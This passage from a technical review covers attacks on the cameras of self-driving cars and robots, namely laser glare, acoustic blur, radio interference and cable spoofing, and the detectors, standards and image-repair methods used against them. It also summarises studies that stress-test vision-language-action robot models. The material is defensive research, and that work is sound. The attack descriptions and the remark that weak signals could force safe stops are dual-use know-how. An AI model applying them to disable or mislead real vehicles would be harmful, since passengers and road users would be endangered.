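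*Phantom Menace* is the broadest test of camera attacks on such robots. Lu and colleagues simulated six attacks at three strengths each: laser glare, projected images, coloured stripes from a laser, colour strips from radio interference, frames stitched together in the wrong place, and blur from sound. For the glare, they recorded the pattern a real laser produced in a camera and added it to the simulated pictures. They tested four models, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, on tabletop tasks such as moving objects to a given place.

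All of the models were vulnerable, but the harm varied with the model, the task and the attack. The researchers then attacked a real robot arm with one camera facing the table and another on its wrist, and the physical attacks could make it misbehave too. This is stronger evidence than damage to stored pictures, because the robot had to act on the images from its cameras.

The researchers assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model or the type of sensor, but they searched for effective attack settings in simulation before using them on the real arm. An attacker would need a similar model to do the same, and would have to know whether the camera has a stabiliser before trying to blur its picture with sound. The physical tests therefore show what a well-prepared attacker could achieve, and someone who had to guess the settings would probably do worse.

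Random noise can also make a robot fail its tasks. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a vision-language-action model failed 48 percent of its tasks under Gaussian noise, 83 percent under speckle noise and 85 percent under salt-and-pepper noise. Some of these failures may not be due to the noise, since such models also fail on clean images.

The paper attributes the difference to sharp, local changes in brightness, which it describes as more disruptive than evenly distributed noise. That explanation fits salt-and-pepper noise better than speckle, which changes nearly every pixel that isn't black. Unequal noise strengths could also explain the difference.

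In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested robot-control models against 17 disturbances to actions, instructions, surroundings and observations, and found them most fragile to disturbed actions. Existing models built to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. A robot that copes with a noisy picture may therefore still fail to recover once a bad picture has made it move the wrong way.

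## Detecting damaged or tampered frames

A car that detects a damaged frame can ignore it before the error affects the steering. Software can look for damage in the image itself or monitor the sensor's optically black pixels, which no light reaches. With link authentication, the camera attaches a code to its data that reveals changes made on the way to the processor. Each of these checks misses attacks made through some entry points.

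| Entry point | Checks on the picture | Optically black pixels | Link authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud or tape on the lens | Can work | No | No |
| Dazzling light | Can work, but glare looks similar | No | No |
| Sound against the stabiliser | Good at finding blur | No | No |
| Radio interference with the link | Can work after training on colour strips | Yes | Yes |
| Device or false frames on the cable | Only if the picture looks odd | No | Yes |
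| Software that edits finished pictures | Only if the picture looks odd | No | No |

### Checks on the picture

PSNR and SSIM can't be used to detect damaged frames on the road because they compare a damaged frame with a clean copy, and REVIVE's quality check has the same problem. A car has to check each frame using only its content, or compare it with the previous frame and the views from neighbouring cameras.

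One simple check measures sharpness. For each pixel, it adds up the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result, called the Laplacian, is near zero on a smooth surface and large at an edge. Blur softens edges, so the Laplacian varies less across the picture, while noise makes it vary more. On a blank wall, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives the Laplacian a variance of 4σ² + 16σ² = 20σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 25 therefore gives the Laplacian a standard deviation of about 112, which is easy to detect. An adversarial example that moves each value up or down by 1 gives it a standard deviation of only about 4.5 if its pattern is as irregular as noise. A camera's ordinary noise can easily produce the same variation, so no threshold would separate the two.

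*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested several checks in the CARLA simulator against blur that imitated a sound attack, colour strips that imitated radio interference, and faint ghost objects. The ghost objects are closer to adversarial examples, because they are designed to make object detectors report things that aren't there while changing each colour value only slightly.

The researchers first measured how often an attack has to damage the camera's pictures to be effective. Two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1.1-kilometre route in heavy traffic with damage in every picture, every fourth or every eleventh. Their other sensors worked normally. At 20 pictures a second, the sparsest attack damaged fewer than two each second. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.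 A car that finishes the route but hits three vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6.

| Agent | Damage | Every picture | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser (100 with clean pictures) | Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| | Strongest ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| | Strongest colour strips | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser (74.2 with clean pictures) | Blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| | Strongest ghost objects | 50 | 35 | 42 |
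| | Strongest colour strips | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Constant blur ruined both agents' driving, and less frequent blur did less harm. The scores for ghost objects and colour strips are less regular, and Interfuser even scored higher with strips in every eleventh picture than with clean pictures. Each score seems to come from a single drive, so chance probably plays a large part. Still, Transfuser had no collisions in its clean drive and at least one in each of the six drives with the sparsest attacks. A detector that needs a second or two of continuous damage to react could miss such attacks.

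The researchers' own detector, AD², examines pictures from three cameras at two successive moments. One part of the network compares the cameras' overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The network then labels the newer pictures as clean or as showing one of the three attacks. The researchers trained it on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The table shows the share of each kind of picture that the detectors labelled correctly.

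| Detector | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Colour strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness score | 90% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Reconstruction error | 1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CyberDet, an earlier neural network | 98% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sharpness score missed most colour strips, probably because strips leave the shapes of objects intact. The reconstruction check learns the main patterns in normal pictures, rebuilds each new picture's features from those patterns and measures the difference between the original and rebuilt features. Its 100 percent score for colour strips is misleading because it labelled nearly every picture without blur, including the clean ones, as having strips.

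AD² is also smaller and faster than CyberDet, with 1.1 million parameters instead of 23.5 million and a running time of 0.16 milliseconds per sample instead of 0.26 on a workstation graphics card. But it was trained on all three attacks, so its perfect score is little evidence that it can detect mud, salt-and-pepper noise or other damage that wasn't in its training data. Mud that stays in place would also look the same at both moments, so only the comparison between cameras could reveal it.

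The test also did not include an attacker who knows how the detector works. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio signals, which are hard to produce amid background interference. This is a reasonable argument for physical attacks, but malicious software can set every pixel exactly.

### Why most alarms would be false

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean pictures, it raises about 108 false alarms an hour, or nearly two a minute.

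Attacks are presumably much rarer. Suppose someone attacks the car for ten seconds once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the detector catches all 300 damaged pictures. Over those 1,000 hours it also raises about 108,000 false alarms, so fewer than 0.3 percent of its alarms are real. CyberDet had an overall accuracy of 98.1 percent but flagged 2.5 percent of clean samples, which would mean 2,700 false alarms an hour.

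AD² had a perfect score, with no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/1,780, or about 0.17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate would be a serious problem, because it would mean roughly 180 false alarms an hour. The samples also came from a single route, one second apart, so many of them probably looked alike and provide less evidence than 1,780 independent samples would.

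Waiting for several alarms in a row may not prevent false alarms, because their causes often last for many frames. If low sun confuses the detector for two seconds, all 60 frames may trigger it. Three consecutive false alarms can therefore occur more often than they would if errors were independent, in which case their probability would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and they would occur about once in 9,000 hours.

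Rain, glare and night are likely to cause false alarms because they change a picture in the same ways as an attack. Drops on the lens blur parts of the scene, the sun turns pixels white much as a laser does, and a camera that amplifies a weak signal at night also amplifies its noise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who studied radio interference, warn that lighting, texture and movement can all resemble an attack, so a detector that relies on the scene needs very varied training data.

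An alarm caused by glare is false if the detector is meant to identify attacks, but it may be correct if the detector is meant to judge whether the picture is good enough to drive by. A car can therefore make good use of a detector that can't distinguish mud thrown by a vandal from mud thrown up by a lorry, but that detector wouldn't help an investigator determine whether someone attacked the car.

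### Pixels that should stay dark

Optically black pixels avoid the problem of scenery because they never receive any light from it. They collect charge and pass through the readout just like the pixels next to them, so interference that disturbs the picture tends to disturb them too. The detector that Zhang, Yang and colleagues built compares each black pixel's value K with a threshold θ:

K > θ: attack

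K ≤ θ: no attack

Without an attack, K consists only of the sensor's own noise. Let N(x) be the probability that this noise is no greater than x. The threshold should then satisfy N(θ) = 1 − ε, where ε is a small false-alarm rate. (The paper prints N(θ) = ε, which would flag almost every clean frame, so it presumably means 1 − ε.)

Interference that adds δ to the pixel escapes notice only if the noise is no greater than θ − δ. The probability of this is N(θ − δ) for one row. If rows are independent, the probability of escaping in all r affected rows is

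P = [N(θ − δ)]^r

If each row has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that all of them escape is 11 percent for ten rows and about 1 in 70,000 for 50. But an attacker may need to disrupt only two rows, since losing two is enough to cause a wide colour strip, and the chance that both escape is 64 percent. The receiver also discards the lost rows' black pixels with the rest of their data. The researchers still expect the neighbouring row to reveal the attack, because it is already collecting light when the interference arrives.

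The same multiplication also raises the defender's false alarm rate. The default sensor in the study supplied 16 black pixels in each of 1,944 rows, so each frame has 31,104 chances of a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1 percent of frames, the operator would have to set ε at about 3 in 10 million.

The standard deviation of all the black pixels in a frame was a better score, averaging 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one. The researchers attacked four sensor models connected to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and varied the signal's frequency, power, duration, distance and angle. Heat alone barely changed the score in tests at sensor temperatures from 14 to 50 °C.

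They report ROC-AUC and the equal error rate. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames it misses equals the share of clean frames it wrongly flags.

| Sensor | ROC-AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
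| IMX219 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

Two of the sensors had equal error rates below 0.027, which the paper's summary gives as the lowest. The check takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi, so processing time is no obstacle, but each sensor model needed its own threshold.

An error rate of 0.027 would still mean about 2,900 false alarms an hour at 30 frames a second. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest removing them with a majority vote over several frames. They also calculate that an attacker would escape detection in all 30 frames of one second with a probability of 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This assumes that detection errors are independent between frames. An attacker whose signal is weak enough to escape once may well escape every time, because the signal and the sensor stay the same. The attacker may also need only one or two undetected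 frames each second.

Even weak signals can be detected. Below 2 watts, the colour strips were barely noticeable, but the black pixels still revealed the attack. With the antenna 20 centimetres away, the score was no different from normal, but no strips were visible either.

The researchers carried out all of these attacks in a laboratory, at distances of 5 to 20 centimetres. They argue that distance shouldn't matter, because any interference strong enough to disturb the picture will also disturb the black pixels. They had to imitate the black pixels by covering ordinary ones, since most manufacturers don't let users read the real ones. A manufacturer would have to build the check into the camera's firmware or let users read the black pixels. According to the paper, a leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed that this is feasible. The effect of ageing on the sensor is still unknown.

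Black pixels don't reveal attacks that use light or sound. A sticker on the lens can't make them darker, and software that edits the picture does so after the sensor has captured it.

### Authenticating the camera link

Radio interference corrupts data blindly, but a device spliced into the cable could replace a picture with a convincing fake. Ordinary checksums don't prevent this, because the device can compute a correct checksum for the fake. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* adds a stronger check to CSI-2, the link standard that this industry group maintains. In outline, it works as follows:

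1. The sensor and the processor confirm each other's identity and set up a secure session with secret keys.
2. The sensor uses a key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, from the image data and sends it along.
3. The processor computes the tag again from the data it receives. If the two tags differ, something has changed the data.

This method uses a secret that both ends share. People often call it signing, although a digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the aim as guaranteeing authentic data from the sensor to the processor within a closed system.

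The protection runs from chip to chip, including any bridges in between. This matters in cars, where CSI-2 data often travels longer distances over a coaxial cable in proprietary formats, as Kühr and colleagues note. The protection also makes it harder to install a fake or substandard camera.

If an authentication tag covers the whole frame, a frame with missing rows would fail the check. If each message has its own tag, the remaining rows would still pass, so the receiver would also have to check that no rows were missing. Authentication can't recover the lost data in either case.

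It also can't detect damage that happens before the sensor computes the tag. An image of mud on the lens, for example, still gets a valid tag. The rainbow bands described earlier would pass too if they arise before the signal becomes digital, though black pixels might reveal them. The tag also can't reveal changes that software makes to the picture after the processor has checked it. This includes the attack in Kyrkou and colleagues' scenario if the malicious program runs on the processor itself.

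Commands to the camera also need protection. An attacker who could change the exposure settings might darken every picture, and the tags would still match because the sensor took those pictures. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification for protecting the control channel came out in December 2025. Image data has had protection since version 2.0 of the Camera Service Extensions in April 2024, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*. The group scheduled updates for 2026 that halve the number of handshake operations, so secure video starts sooner after the car is switched on.

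MIPI Alliance's standard lets manufacturers encrypt and authenticate the whole frame, authenticate only part of it, or turn protection off, depending on the camera's limits on computing power and heat. A car that uses the standard may therefore still accept altered pixels in an unprotected part of the frame.

Some cameras don't use a CSI-2 link. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a Kia Niro equipped with a camera that sends pictures to a computer over Ethernet in the GigE Vision format. The experiment simulated an attacker who had already broken into that network and could reach the camera's data. A camera like this needs authentication on its own network, because MIPI's framework applies to CSI-2 data.

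### What the vehicle rules require

No major vehicle rule sets a minimum detection rate for damaged frames. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them, detect attacks and keep data that allows investigators to analyse the attacks. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year.

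The regulation lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider, including interference with sensors, their replacement with unauthorised hardware and manipulation of the information they collect. The list doesn't name cameras, and its example of manipulation is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. One suggested countermeasure is to compare data from different sources, which could reveal a covered lens if radar detects a car that the camera misses. For interference with sensors, however, the listed countermeasure is security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop interference from a radio transmitter next to the cable. In that case, the manufacturer has to find another suitable measure.

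ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) sets requirements for managing these risks from a vehicle's design to its disposal. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency considers the UN regulation a close match for the standard. The standard does not prescribe specific technologies (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021), so a manufacturer can comply without black-pixel monitoring or authenticated camera links if its risk assessment supports that choice.

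A dirty lens falls under different standards depending on how it got dirty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system performing poorly when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't cope with glare. It expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. A safety analysis would therefore cover mud splashed from a puddle but not mud applied by an attacker, which belongs in a security analysis, if anywhere. The car has to handle both in the same way. ISO plans to revise this standard.

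### After the alarm

The mildest response is to discard the frame and wait for the next one. This works against brief interference, because tracking software can compensate for a few missing frames, but not against mud, which stays on the lens.

After an alarm, the car can rely on other sensors, but only if its software accepts their data without confirmation from the camera. Camera-radar models that discard unmatched radar points would then have to combine the data differently.

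Slowing down gives the remaining sensors more time. If the damage continues, the car can stop, but it needs some view of the road while it brakes. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller with precomputed actions such as parking safely. They didn't test this, and the anomaly detector in the 2025 CARLA study didn't trigger such a response.

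A car can't stop for every alarm when dozens an hour are false. It could just discard the picture after a single alarm, slow down after several within a second or two, and stop only if they persist. Caution delays a car even without an attack. Interfuser has a safety controller that makes it drive slowly and stop as a precaution, and with clean pictures it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route.

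A detector that orders a safe stop helps an attacker who only wants to stop the car. When Transfuser received the strongest colour strips in every picture, it got stuck after about 3 metres without hitting anything, and a safe stop would have given the attacker much the same result. Such a detector might even make the attack easier, because the attacker would only need to set off the alarm rather than mislead the perception model. The black-pixel detector reacts to signals too weak to cause clearly visible strips, so a less powerful transmitter could halt a car that stops whenever this alarm persists.

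## Filtering, restoring and training on damaged images

A car that detects a damaged frame may still be able to use it. Software can repair the picture before it reaches the perception model, or developers can train the model on damaged pictures so that it works without repair. Both methods can undo much of the harm from noise, but they cannot recover what a blanked region hides unless another frame or sensor captured it.

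### What filters can repair

The oldest repair methods replace each pixel with a value computed from a small window around it. In this example, one pixel on a grey road has turned white:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 102 | 98 |
| Middle | 101 | **255** | 99 |
| Bottom | 103 | 97 | 100 |

A median filter sorts the nine values in a 3×3 window and takes the fifth. The sorted list here is 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103, 255, so the white pixel becomes 100. An averaging filter adds the values and divides by nine, which gives 117. The white pixel also lies in the windows of its eight neighbours and raises each of their averages by about 17, so averaging spreads the white dot into a faint nine-pixel smudge.

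Averaging removes slightly more Gaussian noise than the median filter, reducing a standard deviation of 25 to about 8 rather than about 10.

The median filter fails when most of the pixels in the window are black or when most are white. If salt-and-pepper noise replaces 10 percent of the values, about one in 15,000 is still black or white after filtering, compared with about 4 percent if the noise replaces 40 percent.

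A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives more weight to those about as bright as the central pixel, which keeps edges sharp. But an isolated white pixel resembles none of its neighbours, so the filter hardly changes it.

None of these filters can fill a large blank. Where the window lies entirely inside the blank, all its values are the same, so the median and the average equal the value already there. On the blank's straight edge, six of the window's nine pixels are blank, so a median filter changes nothing. It only rounds off the corners, where four of the nine are blank. To remove a blank of 100 by 100 pixels, the window would have to be about 142 pixels wide, so that the blank filled less than half of it. The same filter would also erase an undamaged image of a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high.

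Filters damage clean pictures in the same way. Suppose a distant lane marking is one pixel wide and has a pixel value of 200, while the road around it has a value of 80. A 3×3 median filter erases the marking because six of the nine pixels in a window centered on it show road. Averaging over the same window lowers the marking's value to 120 and spreads it across three pixels.

### How DriveGuard works

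DriveGuard, the repair network that Kyrkou and colleagues published in 2021, is an autoencoder. It compresses a picture into a smaller set of features and rebuilds the picture from them. The final version has four main parts:

1. An encoder with four layers lowers the resolution and extracts features.
2. A decoder with four layers rebuilds a picture of the original size.
3. Two skip connections carry features from the first and third encoder layers directly to the decoder, because compression would otherwise lose fine detail.
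4. A second input takes in the previous frame. Two layers process it separately, and the third encoder layer combines the result with the features of the current frame.

The decoder receives fine detail only from the current frame, so objects stay in their present positions. The previous frame contributes coarser features that can help fill a gap.

The network uses separable convolutions to save computation. An ordinary layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A separable layer first filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 weights. The paper calls the network lightweight but gives no running time.

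During training, the network minimises a loss that combines squared error with structural similarity:

L = 1 × MSE + 0.1 × (1 − SSIM)

The SSIM term is usually larger than the MSE term, even though MSE has the larger weight, because MSE is so small on the 0–1 scale. The textured window used to introduce SSIM has an MSE of 0.006 whether it is painted flat grey or brightened by 20. The SSIM term is 0.087 for the grey window and 0.002 for the brighter one, so the total loss is about eleven times higher when the pattern disappears. At the final network's average scores, the SSIM term is about ten times the MSE term.

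The researchers trained DriveGuard on 3,900 street photographs of German and other cities from the Cityscapes dataset, and 1,800 pictures from the CARLA simulator in varied weather and light. One frame in four was clean. DriveGuard gets no label showing whether a picture is damaged, so it also has to learn to leave clean pictures unchanged.

They tested five levels of damage. Each level combined stronger noise with more lines and blanks:

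| Level | Salt-and-pepper share | Variance of the other noise | Lines and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1–13 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 13–25 |
| 3 | 30% | 9 | 25–37 |
| 4 | 40% | 16 | 37–49 |

As discussed earlier, the scale of the variances is unclear. Because every kind of damage increased together, the results can't show which kind was hardest to repair.

### DriveGuard's results

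The segmentation model DeepLabv3 then labelled the repaired CARLA pictures. The scores are averages over the damage levels.

| Repair method | Pixel accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Two frames, combined loss | 67.9% | 0.302 |
| One frame with skip connections, combined loss | 61.5% | 0.263 |
| The same, SSIM loss only | 61.2% | 0.257 |
| The same, squared error only | 57.1% | 0.243 |
| Plain autoencoder, squared error only | 52.9% | 0.202 |
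| Bilateral filter | 54.5% | 0.199 |
| Median filter | 52.8% | 0.248 |

The plain autoencoder did no better than the filters overall, and on clean images it lowered pixel accuracy from about 75 to about 60 percent. Adding skip connections helped, and giving the network the previous frame as well as the current one helped more. All the networks were trained on images with blanked regions, but only the two-frame version could recover the hidden content. In one example, it restored a missing lane line and an arrow on the road.

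The figures Kyrkou and colleagues report don't support their claim that DriveGuard restored segmentation of "heavily distorted images" to within 5–6 percent of the original model's performance on clean ones. On clean images, the two-frame version reached a pixel accuracy of 74.9 percent, the same as without DriveGuard. Its average was 67.9 percent, 7 points lower. If that average includes the clean level, as the count of five levels suggests, the four damaged levels averaged 66.2 percent, almost 9 points below the clean result.

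The paper also reports accuracy above 70 percent for attacks that weren't extreme and above 60 percent for extreme ones. The average was 66.2 percent, so at most two of the four damaged levels can have exceeded 70 percent. The 5–6 percent figure therefore fits the milder levels, while the loss under extreme damage could have been almost 15 points.

The tests used the same kinds of damage as the training, so they don't show how DriveGuard handles colour strips, blur or a real smear of mud. They also didn't include an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could exploit DriveGuard's reliance on the previous frame by keeping the blanks in the same place. If blanks cover a fifth of each picture and move to new random positions every time, the previous frame shows about 80 percent of what the current blanks hide. If they stay in place, the previous frame shows almost nothing of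 the hidden area except objects that have just moved behind the blanks. Malicious software could also alter the picture after DriveGuard has repaired it.

Kyrkou and colleagues present a separate repair network as more universal than retraining each perception model. They didn't test this by training DeepLabv3 on the damaged images or by using DriveGuard with a second perception model.

### Do newer repair networks help detectors?

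Newer studies often judge repair networks by how well a detector works on the repaired pictures. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) ran an unchanged YOLOv8 detector on drone pictures with single and combined kinds of damage. The detector's mAP50 was 0.542 on clean pictures, 0.097 on damaged ones and 0.252 after the best repair, which recovered about 35 percent of the loss. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), also tested on aerial pictures, recovered about 75 percent of the loss for a detector trained only on clean pictures. The two studies used different pictures and damage, so the figures don't show which network is better.

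Repair may still help even if the detector has trained on damaged pictures. *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) trained separate detectors on clean, degraded and restored satellite pictures. The detector for clean pictures had an mAP50 of 75.9 percent. Heavy degradation lowered this by 8.6 percent, and the detector for restored pictures reached 72.4 percent. This suggests that the repair network made information easier to use than the small detector could by itself, at least for the degradation typical of satellite cameras.

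Repairing damaged pictures can improve a detector's average performance while making its results worse on many individual pictures. Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, applied four kinds of damage at three strengths to 200 COCO photographs and repaired each picture with a network specialised in that kind of damage. In 18.1 percent of cases, the repair lowered the detector's F1 score or made it miss more objects. One repaired picture looked cleaner, but the detector labelled a cow as a horse, and with higher confidence. In another, removing real rain made the detector detect a car that wasn't there.

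TaskGuard tries to reject harmful repairs without a clean picture for comparison, which REVIVE's quality check needed. If R is the difference between the repaired and the damaged picture, and G is the gradient of the detector's loss for the damaged picture, the estimated benefit of the repair is

B = −G · R

A positive value means that the repair should lower the loss. Computing G normally requires the correct labels, which a car doesn't have, so TaskGuard uses the detector's results on the repaired picture as provisional labels. It computes B for 64 parts of the picture and combines these values with the detector's confidence and the size of the change.

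Pham trained the check on Gaussian noise only and tested it on motion blur, rain and defocus. The check reduced the share of cases in which the detector did worse, from 18.3 to 11.6 percent, and kept 98.8 percent of the AP the detector achieved with every repair. The main weakness is the provisional labels. If a repair adds a convincing false car, that car becomes a label, and the error may pass the check.

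### Training on damaged pictures

Developers can add damaged pictures to the perception model's training data instead of repairing its input. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. After training on clean pictures, it correctly labelled about 25 percent of pictures in which salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20 percent of the pixels. Adding this noise to 10 to 20 percent of the training pictures raised that accuracy to about 91 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 90 percent.

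The researchers tested each model only on the kind of damage it had trained on, but an attacker can choose another kind. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether training on one kind of damage helps with another. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9 to 75.3 percent but made little or no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise likewise didn't help with blur. Neither kind of training noticeably changed accuracy on clean pictures.

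With 1,000 test pictures, the study could have missed a gain of a point or two, but not one close to the 10-point gain on blurred pictures. The result also fits Ford and colleagues' finding that JPEG compression undid most of the benefit of training on noisy pictures.

Training on a broader mixture works better. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with computer-generated pictures, style transfer and simple random changes. Style transfer repaints a picture with the colours and textures of another, so the model can't rely on a single kind of surface appearance. The classifiers reached 93.5 percent accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 with many kinds of damage, and 50.9 percent on a harder collection with 200 classes. Style transfer made the generated pictures less realistic by a standard measure but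 more useful for training.

These experiments all used classifiers and mostly small pictures, so the results may not hold for detectors.

### Training detectors on colour strips

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues used their simulation of lost rows to train three object detectors. They fine-tuned the detectors on 700 COCO photographs and tested them on another 300. Lost rows shift the picture, so the researchers moved and resized the labelled boxes to match.

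They also fine-tuned each detector on the same pictures without strips, to separate the effect of the strips from that of extra training. The table gives mAP50:95.

| Detector | Clean test, no fine-tuning | Strips, no fine-tuning | Strips, after clean fine-tuning | Strips, after fine-tuning on strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
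| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Fine-tuning on strips recovered about a third of the loss for DETR and YOLOX, and less than a quarter for Faster R-CNN. Extra training on clean pictures, the control, made DETR and YOLOX worse, perhaps because they memorised details of the 700 pictures over 150 rounds of training. Compared with the control, fine-tuning on strips improved DETR by 0.09 but Faster R-CNN by only 0.02.

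Both training and testing used simulated strips, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to real radio interference. The researchers also didn't report how well the detectors worked on clean pictures after training on strips. A carmaker would need that figure because nearly all the pictures a car receives are clean.

### Repairing features inside the model

A third approach keeps the perception model's weights fixed and adds small trained modules between its layers. These modules repair features instead of pixels. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, give the model a memory of earlier frames:

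z̃ₜ = β × zₜ + (1 − β) × z̃ₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is a feature of the current frame, z̃ₜ₋₁ is the stored value from the previous frame, and z̃ₜ is the value the model uses. A small network sets β, between 0 and 1, for each feature. If part of the picture is missing, it can set β low so that the model relies mostly on the stored value. For example, with a stored value of 8, a current value of 0 and a β of 0.1, the model uses 7.2.

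The researchers tested this on the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ with street scenes from a video game. They trained separate modules for each kind of damage.

| Damage | Mean IoU without modules | Mean IoU with modules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Missing patches | 0.060 | 0.405 |
| Impulse noise | 0.051 | 0.399 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.109 | 0.337 |

The modules almost completely undid the harm from missing patches and impulse noise. But each patch had only a 10 percent chance of being missing in any frame, so memory nearly always contained a recent view of it. The chance of losing the same patch five frames in a row was 1 in 100,000. Mud hides the same patch in every frame, so the stored view of it fades. With β at 0.1, only 12 percent of the original value remains after 20 frames, and by then the scene has changed.

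Combining several of these modules can also cause problems. In a test on video denoising, Dutson and colleagues combined modules for compression and impulse noise without further training. The PSNR was 28.4 dB when the pictures were compressed before the noise was added, but 25.3 dB when the noise was added first. Compression smears the specks, making them harder for the noise module to detect.

The same study directly compares the modules with retraining, which is rare. In rainy scenes, the modules raised the denoising network's PSNR from 21.4 to 28.6 dB. Fine-tuning the whole network without modules gave 32.2 dB, and combining the two gave 32.6 dB. The ranking was the same for snow. Retraining thus gave better individual frames, but the modules reduced flicker more.

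Modules can also help models that combine a camera with lidar. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) trained small modules on 12 kinds of image damage and added them to two unchanged detectors. Under Gaussian camera noise, a module for camera features raised the AP for cars from 70.5 to 75.3 percent in one detector, MVX-Net. A similar module lowered it from 81.4 to 80.8 percent in the other detector, which had lost much less to the noise. The researchers don't assume that such modules can recover completely missing evidence.

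### Choosing between repair and retraining

Neither restoring images first nor training on damaged ones gives the best results in every comparison. Gupta and colleagues compared training on real bad weather, training on simulated weather and restoring the images first. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) reports that they found restored images didn't necessarily give the best detection. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) trained a restoration network and a detector together. On real images taken in haze or darkness, this method scored 2.0 to 2.9 points of mAP higher than the other methods tested.

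Retraining usually adds no delay, because the model keeps its size. Repair takes extra time for every picture. In Pham's test, a detector needed 27 milliseconds per picture on its own and about 667 milliseconds with repair, although the second figure includes the time to start the repair program. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in the extra 640 milliseconds. TaskGuard's check added another 136 milliseconds. Repair can be faster than this. Choudhry and Das measured 22.7 milliseconds for REVIVE's processing before detection, and a car at the same speed travels about 30 centimetres in that time.

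Repair takes less development work than retraining if a car runs many perception models. One repair network can serve them all, while developers have to retrain each model separately and do so again for each new version. Repair is also the only option for a carmaker that buys a model without access to its weights. But a repair that helps one model may harm another. When Pham repaired pictures damaged by Gaussian noise, the repair raised the loss of the detector YOLO11s in 19.5 percent of cases and the loss of the detector RT-DETR in 28.5 percent. Developers would therefore have to test the repair network with every model that uses it.

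The most serious risk of repair is that the network invents content. A repaired image does not show which pixels came from the camera and which the network filled in. If the network fills a blank with empty road, the detector may report with high confidence that the way is clear. A retrained detector can make the same mistake, but it still receives the blank, and its developers can train it to treat hidden areas as unknown. A repair network could offer similar protection by marking the pixels it fills in, provided the driving software treats those areas as unseen and slows down.
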